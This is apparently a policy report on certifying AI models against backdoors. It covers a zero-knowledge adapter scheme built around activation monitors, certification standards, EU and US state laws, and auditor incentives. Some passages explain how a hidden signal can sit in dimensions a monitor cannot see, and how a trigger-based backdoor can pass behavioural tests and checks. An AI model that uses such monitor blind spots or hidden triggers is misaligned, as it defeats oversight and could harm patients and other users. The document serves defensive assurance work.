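The buyer's software may include a monitor that checks the model's internal values for signs of trouble. Many monitors measure only some combinations of these values. If *M* is the matrix that defines those combinations and *x* is the model's internal state, the monitor measures only *Mx*, so it cannot detect a change *d* to *x* when *Md* = 0. In GPT-2, one such monitor covers 128 of the 768 dimensions of the internal state, which leaves 640 in which an adapter could receive a hidden signal.

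An assessor can't reject adapters just for using the hidden dimensions, because harmless ones use them too. An ordinary trained adapter for GPT-2 had 88% of its strength in those dimensions, and a random one had 91%. Dahlem and Vieira therefore have the publisher build the adapter so that it cannot read those dimensions.

An adapter of this kind is the product of two tables, *BA*. *A* determines what it reads from the internal state, and *B* determines what it does with the result. The publisher constructs *A* as

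*A* = *CM*

for some table *C*. Any hidden change *d* then has no effect on the adapter's output, since *BAd* = *BCMd* = 0. The publisher commits to *A* and *C* and proves in zero knowledge that the equation holds. *B* is public, and anyone can compute *M* from the public model. The theorems on undetectable backdoors don't rule this out, because the proof makes no attempt to tell a backdoored adapter from a clean one.

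The proof takes fairly little computation because it covers one equation instead of a whole run of the model. For all 12 layers of GPT-2, the publisher took 555 seconds to produce the proofs and the buyer took 4.1 seconds to check them. The restriction also made the adapters only slightly less useful. In tests on a model with half a billion weights, adapters that could not read three-quarters of the internal dimensions kept 98% to 99% of the improvement of unrestricted adapters.

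The value of the certificate depends heavily on the monitor. The public model can also respond to signals that the monitor doesn't detect, and the adapter's certificate doesn't cover that response. In the same tests, this remaining response was zero with the best monitor but 89% of the unrestricted level with a randomly chosen one. The adapters were about equally useful in both cases, so a buyer who compared only their performance would miss this difference.

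ServeGuard also covers only the part of each layer that determines what information attention passes on. It requires a public base model, and a backdoor already in that model would remain. A separate check confirms that the buyer has loaded the certified adapter, but not that the computer then runs it unchanged. Dahlem and Vieira have used proof-verification software to check the central algebra, but not the full cryptographic argument. They plan to release their code once the paper is accepted.

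The most important limit for the hospital is that an adapter can misuse information even when the monitor has access to it. Dahlem and Vieira built an adapter for GPT-2 that passed every check even though its effect on the output was seven times larger for a chosen trigger than for other prompts. A certified adapter could likewise respond to a drug name with a wrong dose, even if the monitor has access to that name. The monitor would have the information needed to detect this, but someone would have to program it to check for that behaviour.

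## What certification schemes and laws require

Few suppliers can give a buyer a mathematical proof about a model, but many more can show a certificate that cites a standard or a law. Most of these certificates cover how a company manages its work or how a finished application behaves. Several schemes mention poisoning, but none of the main ones clearly requires the assessor to search the weights for a backdoor.

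### ISO/IEC 42001: the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its AI work. The organisation must assess its risks, choose controls to address them, check whether the controls work, and correct what doesn't. An annex lists possible controls, such as recording where data came from, testing systems before release, and managing suppliers. An organisation can leave out a control if it can justify the omission.

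A certification body carries out the assessment by reading the organisation's documents, interviewing staff and inspecting a sample of records. A management-system certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. The certificate names the organisation and the activities it covers, so a buyer can't match it to a particular set of model files.

Suppose the laboratory that trained the hospital's model has this certificate. If the laboratory's procedures require a backdoor scan before every release, the auditor would check that staff ran the scans and followed up any alarms, but would not normally run a scan. A laboratory without such a procedure could also earn the certificate if it had dealt with its risks in another acceptable way. The certificate would not cover the repackager in either case.

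The record-keeping is still useful for tracing which models used a poisoned dataset. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001, found that only 28% of business leaders knew which data sources were used to train or deploy their AI models, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

### AIUC-1: the agent

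AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, programs that use a model to take actions as well as produce text. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also deals in insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, while an audit firm collects evidence about the agent company's controls. Schellman was the first firm authorised to do this. In its announcement, Schellman (2026) lists six principles that the standard covers: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact.

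Certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and AIUC repeats its tests of the agent's behaviour every quarter. Frequent retests make sense for agents because a company can change the model, instructions or connected tools at any time. But if it switches models the day after a test, almost three months could pass before anyone tests the new one.

The scenarios test the agent's behaviour, so they can expose a backdoor only if one of them contains the trigger. This is less likely because the scenarios are based on known incidents, and a competent attacker would choose a trigger that has never caused one.

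AIUC-1's *Security*, an unofficial summary, lists data poisoning as a target of the quarterly red-teaming, along with prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the agent reads) and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its rules). Testers can attempt the last two by sending messages, but they can't poison a model's training data that way because the training is already over. The entry may mean that testers plant false documents in the sources the agent consults. That would be a worthwhile test, but it wouldn't show whether the weights contain a backdoor.

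The same summary lists "model integrity verification" alongside vulnerability scans in a requirement about protecting the deployed model. In that context, "integrity" probably means that nobody has changed the files. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, describes its security part as adversarial testing, access controls, monitoring, and safeguards against prompt injection and jailbreaks, none of which involves analyzing the weights. A buyer who receives an AIUC-1 certificate should therefore ask for the test report and check whether any method used the model's internals.

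### BSI's three schemes

On 14 October 2026, BSI announced three more assessments, each with a different object. Biometric Update describes them.

The first is for high-risk biometric systems, such as software that recognises people at a distance or infers their emotions. It follows the EU AI Act's procedure for assessment by an outside body, which includes a review of the supplier's technical documentation and quality management. Only a notified body, one that a government has designated for the purpose, can issue the formal certificate. BSI had not yet received that designation, so it was running the scheme as a pilot to help suppliers prepare. The Dutch accreditation authority had accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, for the same kinds of systems, but DEKRA had not announced a designation either.

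The second scheme suits the hospital best. BSI tests a finished language-model application, including the customer's data, prompts, safety filters and any system for looking up documents. It can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts and relevant, how often the application produces toxic text, and how well it summarises. The customer receives the results, including strengths and areas for improvement. Of the three schemes, this is the closest to a certificate of analysis, and the hospital could use it to find out how often its discharge letters contain mistakes. But like any test of behaviour, it would miss a drug-name backdoor unless the test inputs included the drug's name.

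In the third scheme, BSI uses two existing frameworks, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from ISO/IEC, to judge how a supplier manages the risks of one product, model or component. Successful suppliers get a certificate, a technical report and the right to display BSI's Mark of Trust. The scheme is narrower than ISO/IEC 42001, which covers a whole organisation, but the assessor still judges how people handle risks. For example, a supplier might list hidden backdoors as a risk and respond by downloading models only from well-known laboratories. An assessor could reasonably accept that control even if nobody had scanned the model.

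The mark on a product page doesn't show which risks the supplier considered or what it did about them. The technical report might, so a buyer should ask for it.

### A scheme that names model poisoning

HITRUST, an American certification organisation with roots in healthcare, covers data poisoning, model poisoning and compromised third-party models in its AI security certification. In a draft of one requirement, HITRUST tells organisations to carry out security assessments, such as red-teaming or penetration testing, that consider threats like poisoning. They must do this before deploying a new model or significantly changed infrastructure, and at least once a year after that.

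This comes closer to requiring a backdoor search than the other schemes do, and it puts the duty on the organisation that deploys the model, whoever trained it. But the draft doesn't require white-box access, a particular scanner or a minimum detection rate, so a red team could "consider" poisoning and still test the model only with prompts. If the hospital bought its letter-writing software from a certified company, it should ask what the company's last assessment involved.

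### What the EU AI Act requires on poisoning

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include AI for listed sensitive purposes, such as biometric identification or hiring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices.

The fifth paragraph of Article 15 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack. These include data poisoning, which manipulates the training data, and model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training. Model poisoning is important for anyone who builds on a downloaded model. If a company fine-tuned the repackaged DeepSeek copy and sold it as part of a high-risk product, that copy would be a pre-trained component, and the company would have to consider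 whether someone had poisoned it.

The words "where appropriate" let the supplier decide which measures are needed, subject to review by an assessor or a regulator. The article doesn't specify a test or how reliably a supplier must detect poisoning. No supplier could currently comply with a law that demanded proof that a model has no backdoor, but a law could require suppliers to report which scanners they used and the results. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, and notes that earlier research had paid them little attention.

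The paragraph also describes the danger as coming from "unauthorised third parties". That phrase fits a stranger who plants documents on the web or an intruder who edits the weights, but it fits badly when the supplier itself plants the backdoor, like the company that trained the bank's loan classifier. Such a supplier would probably break other parts of the Act, but it would also write the technical documentation.

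### Who assesses, and what the certificate covers

For most of the listed sensitive purposes, the supplier checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration that the AI system conforms, with no outside body involved. The exception is biometric systems, whose suppliers can assess themselves only if they have fully applied officially recognised standards or specifications, and otherwise need a notified body. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's own approval procedure, which may involve an outside body.

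The hospital's letter-writing tool may not be high-risk, depending on its intended purpose. If it isn't, these rules don't require a conformity assessment, and the hospital can't expect a certificate under the Act.

When a notified body assesses a biometric system, it follows Annex VII of the Act. It examines the supplier's quality management system and technical documentation, and has access to the training and testing data. It can ask for more evidence or more tests, and must run tests itself if it is not satisfied with the supplier's. It can also request the trained model and its parameters, but it must give reasons and must first have exhausted all other reasonable means of checking and found them insufficient.

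The Act therefore treats access to the weights as a last resort, whereas Casper and colleagues consider it necessary for a rigorous audit. Annex VII's sequence of testing first and requesting the weights last may make sense for checking accuracy, which an assessor can measure from outside. It works poorly for backdoors, because a model with a well-hidden backdoor passes the tests, leaving the assessor without the unsatisfactory result needed to justify requesting the weights.

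If the system passes the assessment, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. The certificate is valid for at most four years for the listed purposes and five years for regulated products, and it can be renewed after a reassessment. The supplier must report changes that might affect compliance, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes the supplier planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial, so a system that continues learning can keep its certificate while its weights change. A buyer who needs to know about one exact file should also ask for its digest.

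A separate standard, BS EN 18286, covers the supplier's quality management system, which the Act requires. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announces the standard and describes it as "providing presumption of conformity" with the Act. This means that authorities assume a supplier that followed the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Resistance to poisoning is a different requirement, so the supplier would still have to show separately that its system complied with Article 15.

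None of this is compulsory yet for the listed purposes. Biometric Update reports that the EU has moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a supplier can commission a readiness assessment or a voluntary certificate, but neither counts as the formal assessment.

Other bodies are still writing the rules for future schemes. In July 2026, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published a draft audit framework for AI systems, described in usd's *A5* (2026), and invited comments until the end of August. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), an international draft, offers guidance to people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI. Its public enquiry runs until 3 November. Both consultations are opportunities to specify when an assessor should examine a model's weights and how to report the result.

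### Illinois: checking a developer against its own framework

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires outside audits of the largest AI developers starting in January 2028. DLA Piper's client alert, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), calls Illinois the first state to require "third-party audits of AI models". Another law firm's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), refers more exactly to audits of AI developers.

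Under the law, a large developer must write and publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. Once a year, it must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with the section of the law on frameworks, which also requires it to follow the framework it published. The audit doesn't cover other sections, such as the one on reporting incidents, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the whole Act.

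One part of the framework relevant to backdoors requires the developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, by its own staff as well as outsiders. If a developer promises that two employees will approve every change to the weights, the auditor might read the rule, inspect the access logs, and check that the approvals are genuine. These checks make it harder for an employee to plant a backdoor alone.

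But the developer could pass the audit with a backdoor in its model. The two employees might have conspired, or the model might have learned the backdoor from poisoned documents the developer collected from the web. To look for the backdoor itself, someone would have to examine the weights with a method such as trigger inversion, which requires different skills and access from the audit and produces a different kind of evidence. The Illinois audit covers this work only indirectly. If a developer's framework promises a backdoor scan, the auditor can check that the scan took place.

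The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The statute does not mention access to the weights, and a developer could argue that the auditor doesn't need them to check compliance. The developer can also restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to work on its premises.

The auditor's report must cover:

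- whether the developer has substantially complied, and any material deviations with the reasons for them
- the developer's internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible
- the audit's methods, the kind of information reviewed, and the people who took part
- conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them

The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. A buyer should read the methods section first, since it should show whether the auditor did more than read documents and interview staff. DLA Piper points out that the law doesn't define "internal controls" or explicitly give state officials the right to see an unredacted report. The law's drafters seem to have expected that officials might obtain one anyway, because they exempted unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests.

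The law is also limited to catastrophic risks. A single incident would have to contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A backdoor that made a model attack computer networks could qualify, but one that occasionally put a wrong dose in a letter for a doctor to sign probably would not, so a developer's framework need not address it.

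The hospital's model is almost certainly outside the law in any case. The audit duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 32 billion weights would therefore need

10²⁶ / (6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens

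to reach the threshold. That is about 2,000 times as much text as Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. An anonymous repackager who only quantises models would not meet either condition.

### California: choosing the auditors

California's two new laws, both from September 2026, concern the auditors more than the models. SB 813 (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show that they are competent and explain which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider each applicant's technical expertise and its independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance after a serious misstatement in an audit report.

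Designation would apply to the assessor, not to the models it examines. The law does not require developers to hire a designated organisation, and the agency must state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Its definition of an audit resembles the Illinois one in referring to the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. But an organisation must also be able to assess the risks of a model itself, so the agency could ask applicants how they would look for backdoors.

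Choosing good criteria will be difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment "an open technical and policy challenge" and warns that it is still very hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends. For backdoor detection, the agency could put applicants through a blind audit.

The legislature also reduced the legal value of a certificate. Under an earlier draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts in some injury and property-damage cases would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model. The plaintiff could still have shown otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. If a supplier presented a clean audit, an injured patient could argue that the auditor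 never looked for a backdoor.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the companion law as dealing with the registration of AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the law creates a state registry and prohibits unregistered people or companies from offering or conducting AI audits. If this law defines an audit as SB 813 does, a firm that only scans models for malware or backdoors may not need to register. A buyer would then have to judge that firm's competence without the state's help.

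Transparency Coalition, which supports such laws, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check company finances. The comparison works reasonably well for compliance audits, where an auditor can check a company's promises against its records. It doesn't work for backdoors, because an accountant can ask a bank to confirm an account balance, but there is no independent record of what a model learned.

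Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of licensing for AI auditors, and DLA Piper reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would have the federal government license and oversee them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

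The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and the hospital's repackager has not signed it. An outside audit of internal controls could reveal that a company lets too many people edit its weights, as in Illinois. A buyer would learn about backdoors in a particular model from the audit only if the company also asked the auditor to test for them.

### The certification body that TrojAI recommended

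In the TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues go further than these laws and recommend that organisations have a dedicated red team or a certification body test models rigorously before deploying them in critical systems. They also call for standardised methods of testing AI security, and advise organisations to combine the tests with checks on a model's origin, filters on the running system, and continuous monitoring.

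They address this advice to organisations in general and do not specifically ask governments to create a certification body. A large bank might be able to employ its own red team, but a single hospital probably could not, and hundreds of hospitals each testing the same popular models would waste a lot of effort. A shared body could test each model once, publish its digest with the results, and build the collection of clean and backdoored models that it needs to check its own methods. Like TrojAI's evaluators, it would have to keep part of that collection secret.

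Germany's National Security Council has decided to set up an institute to assess high-performance AI models and advise on them, according to Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security*. It will begin as a virtual organisation that draws on staff from two existing agencies, including the Federal Office for Information Security. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests advanced models, some before release, mainly for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.

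In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28* advises government agencies to try to break the security of their AI systems before relying on them, and lists model poisoning and backdoor attacks among the threats. Each agency has to arrange this testing itself.

None of these three arrangements is a certification body of the kind Reese and colleagues describe. The German institute could become one if the government gave it the authority to certify models and the means to examine their weights.

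### The schemes compared

The table leaves out the draft frameworks and California's laws, which cover the choice of auditors. In the last column, "indirect" means the assessor may check whether someone else has dealt with the risk.

| Scheme | Object examined | Method | Period of validity | Coverage of backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Documents, interviews and samples of records | Normally three years, with yearly audits | Indirect |
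| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its company's controls | Adversarial tests and an audit | Tests repeated quarterly | Only if a test contains the trigger; no clear duty to search the weights |
| BSI, language-model performance | A finished application | Tests of accuracy, relevance, toxicity and summaries | Biometric Update gives none | Only if a test contains the trigger |
| BSI, product risk management | Risk management for one product | Assessment against NIST and ISO/IEC frameworks | Biometric Update gives none | Indirect |
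| HITRUST AI security | An organisation's security for its AI systems | Assessment against listed requirements | Organisation's own security tests at least yearly | Names model poisoning, but no required search of the weights |
| EU AI Act, notified body (BSI's biometric pilot prepares for this) | A high-risk biometric system and its supplier's quality management | Documents, data and tests; weights as a last resort | Up to four years | Poisoning measures "where appropriate" |
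| EU AI Act, self-assessment | Most other listed high-risk systems | Supplier's own review | No outside certificate; new review after a substantial modification | Same duty, with no outside assessor |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance with the law's framework section | Yearly independent audit | One year | Indirect, through protection of unreleased weights |
| White House accord | A signatory's internal controls | External auditor | No legally binding period | Indirect at most |

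## Who pays the assessor, and who checks the assessor

Under most of these schemes, the company that wants the certificate chooses the assessor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. An assessor that often gives failing results can expect to lose some clients to more lenient competitors.

When the supplier pays the assessor, the certificate can be weakened even if nobody lies. The supplier can ask for a narrow scope, or the assessor can pick the cheapest test that the standard allows. A supplier can also commission several assessments and publish only the best one. Suppose a model has a backdoor that each assessor has an independent 50% chance of finding. If the supplier hires three assessors, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. A buyer who receives a clean report should therefore ask whether the supplier commissioned any others.

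The example hospital can avoid this problem by hiring the assessor itself. It then sets the scope and sees every result. But the managers who chose the model may also want a clean report, and a single hospital can't easily tell a careful assessor from a careless one.

To measure how much these incentives matter, someone has to check assessors' verdicts against the truth. Researchers have done this in two other markets.

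### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An audit firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

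Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the state regulator then ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They chose about half at random for a new system with four changes:

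1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

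The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated the auditors' readings at some of these plants. For particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

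Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants reduced their emissions.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better firms joining. It was also incomplete, since 39% of the particle readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

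The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy-based pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not test it separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another, since repeat readings alone, for example, would give weak incentives if plants could still choose auditors with a reputation for leniency.

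Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to plants across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Software now makes the assignments, and the plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL is a research network to which Duflo and her co-authors belong.

### Trust seals on websites

The American company TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without TRUSTe's seal, using data on about half a million popular sites from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman discloses in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

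The paper also covers a rival privacy seal, BBBOnLine.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

By Bayes' rule, a seal should make a visitor more confident only if

*P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy).

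TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. TRUSTe sites still did worse when Edelman adjusted for traffic and compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

Edelman explains this by adverse selection. If a certificate is easy to get, companies that struggle to earn trust in other ways have the most reason to apply. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own statements and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. Certified sites also paid it up to $7,999 a year, so it lost revenue whenever it refused an applicant.

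But BBBOnLine charged similar fees, and its sites did no worse than others. They may have done better, though 287 sites are too few to be sure. Industry sources credited its more detailed checks on applicants. So an assessor can apparently take the supplier's money and still issue a useful certificate, if it checks applicants thoroughly. These checks also made BBBOnLine slow. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

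TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to make changes first. TRUSTe was defending its own product, and these figures describe its procedures, not how certified sites behaved afterwards. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor looked for problems such as spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy seal did not cover. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to whether a site was safe, but not that the sites broke TRUSTe's rules.

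The FTC (2015), the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly recertifications it had promised. The company paid $200,000 to settle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe's chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out most of its reviews.

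### What carries over to models

The Gujarat experiment depended on a second measurement of the same chimney. Some model assessments are easier to repeat, because a file doesn't change between visits. A second assessor can use the digest to confirm that it has the same files, then repeat the malware scan, the signature check or the accuracy test. A supervising body that did this for one assessment in five would soon catch an assessor that invented its results.

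A verdict of "no backdoor found" is much harder to check. If the second assessor runs the same scanner and also gets a clean result, this confirms that the first assessor ran the scan, but both may have missed a backdoor. No instrument provides an independent check like the college's chimney reading.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman in which whoever hires the auditor randomly changes what the auditor is supposed to measure, then checks whether the auditor reports the change. In Gujarat, repeat readings were a good substitute. A supervising body could apply the scheme to models by slipping backdoored ones into an assessor's ordinary work, disguised as submissions from real clients, since planting a backdoor is easier than proving that none exists.

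If a proper scan finds 88% of the planted backdoors and its misses are independent, the chance of missing five in a row is 0.12⁵, or about one in 40,000. An assessor that passed all five models almost certainly did the scan badly or not at all. The supervising body would have to keep changing the backdoors, or assessors would learn to look only for those. It would also have to include clean models and penalise false alarms, since otherwise an assessor could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

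Random assignment and a common pool also need someone in charge. Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, which gave the plants a reason to cooperate and care about the result. Nobody has comparable power over an anonymous repackager. A group of hospitals could still pay into a pool that assigns assessors at random and shares every report, including the unfavourable ones.

Edelman's findings are a reason to be wary of badges that suppliers can apply for. If a badge for "secure" models were easy to get, someone distributing a poisoned model would have a good reason to get one. The risk is smaller on a hub like Hugging Face, which scans public models whether or not their suppliers ask. Nobody could repeat Edelman's comparison for backdoors today, because there is no reliable way to count the certified models that contain them.

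### The insurer that writes the standard

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that certification makes available. AIUC also decides which audit firms may take part. The vendor picks one of these firms and decides which of its agents the certificate will cover.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. He also cites Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step.

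AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives the company a reason to certify strictly, because it would bear the losses if a certified agent caused damage. They have a commercial interest in this argument, but it has some merit. TRUSTe collected its fee whether or not a certified site behaved well, whereas an insurer that certifies dangerous products may have to pay claims.

However, the insurer only has an incentive to prevent losses that the policy covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a deeper search for backdoors costs $50,000 and the policy pays at most $1 million. The search saves the insurer money only if it lowers the chance of a full claim by more than five percentage points. If a backdoor could cause $20 million of harm, the search would be worthwhile for society if it lowered the chance of that harm by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The insurer would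 also pay nothing for a backdoor that no one triggered while the policy was in force, or for one whose victims never learned what had caused the harm.

Insurance should therefore make AIUC more careful about frequent, visible failures than about rare, hidden ones. A buyer who wants to rely on the founders' argument should ask what the policy covers, up to what amount, and how much of the risk AIUC has passed to other insurers.

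### The catalogue owner and its scanner

Microsoft chose HiddenLayer to scan models in its Azure catalogue, and HiddenLayer lists Microsoft's venture fund, M12, among its investors. A clean scan benefits Microsoft by making the catalogue more attractive and advertising a company that Microsoft partly owns. HiddenLayer also has reason to please Microsoft, an important customer and investor.

None of this is evidence that HiddenLayer has ever softened a result. Both companies would also be embarrassed if a verified model turned out to contain malware. A buyer can easily work around this conflict of interest, at least for open models, by downloading the files and scanning them with a tool from an unconnected company.

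### An auditor's criticism of the White House accord

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to bring in outside auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them.

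Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, as the article states. Stricter rules on who may do this work could bring the company more business. Desai also praises a joint offering of SOC 2, a common audit of a company's security controls, and AIUC-1, for which Schellman is an authorised auditor.

The criticism is still a good one. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting, explain their methods and submit to independent review of their quality. These demands are reasonable, but rules for auditors may not be enough. Auditors in Gujarat already had strict rules, and many still filed false reports until the researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them.

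An assessor's employee who hopes for a job at an AI developer also has a conflict of interest, and may hesitate to write a damning report about that developer. A bill in the New York State Assembly would let a state office bar employees of accredited verifiers from working for a frontier developer for a period after they leave the verifier. The office could also revoke a verifier's accreditation and set the level of access that large developers must give verifiers.

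### What an assessor owes when it is wrong

Courts could also make assessors more careful by holding them liable for mistakes, but assessors may try to prevent this through their terms and conditions. Edelman found that TRUSTe's terms prohibited visitors from relying on its certifications, although the seal was meant to reassure them. BBBOnLine's terms disclaimed liability for its listings.

The hospital should look for similar clauses before it relies on an assessor's report. The terms might allow only the assessor's client to rely on the report, limit damages to the fee, or exclude liability for anything the tests did not find. If the supplier commissioned the report, the hospital may have no contract with the assessor at all. The hospital can at least negotiate these terms if it commissions its own assessment.

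Edelman suggests that a certifier should be liable for negligence if it falls short of a reasonable standard of care. Plaintiffs have sued rating agencies and financial auditors on this basis, with mixed results. For backdoors, the standard of care would be hard to define. A court could reasonably blame an assessor that never ran the scan it reported, but not one that missed a backdoor no existing method could find.

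Liability also affects what assessors are willing to say. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites a commenter who thought that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. This would work well for "Did this scanner flag this file?" but badly for "Is this model secure?" An assessor afraid of being sued would prefer the first question. Its certificate would be more honest, but less useful to a buyer who didn't notice how little it covered, so NTIA's insistence that auditors disclose their scope and methods is important.

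NTIA adds that independent evaluation may need liability for auditors and legal protection for researchers. Legal protection matters because outsiders often find what a certifier missed. According to Edelman, the proof of violations that came to light at TRUSTe's certified sites came from outside complaints, not from TRUSTe. A researcher who finds a backdoor in a certified model should be able to publish without fearing a lawsuit from the supplier.

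### Who certifies the certifiers?

In accreditation, an outside body checks whether an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent. The UK's national accreditation body is UKAS. In 2025, the British government decided that it was too early to rely on accreditation for assessors who certify models, though it would be a natural requirement.

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees. Firms that assess other companies' systems make up a relatively small part of that market. The ministry wants the market to improve and to grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to over £18.8 billion by 2035. It admits that the quality of what these companies sell is currently unclear. Some certificates for AI assurance skills exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues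 them.

The ministry considered three ways to raise quality:

- professional certification or registration for the individuals who do the work
- certification of particular processes, such as a performance test
- accreditation of whole firms

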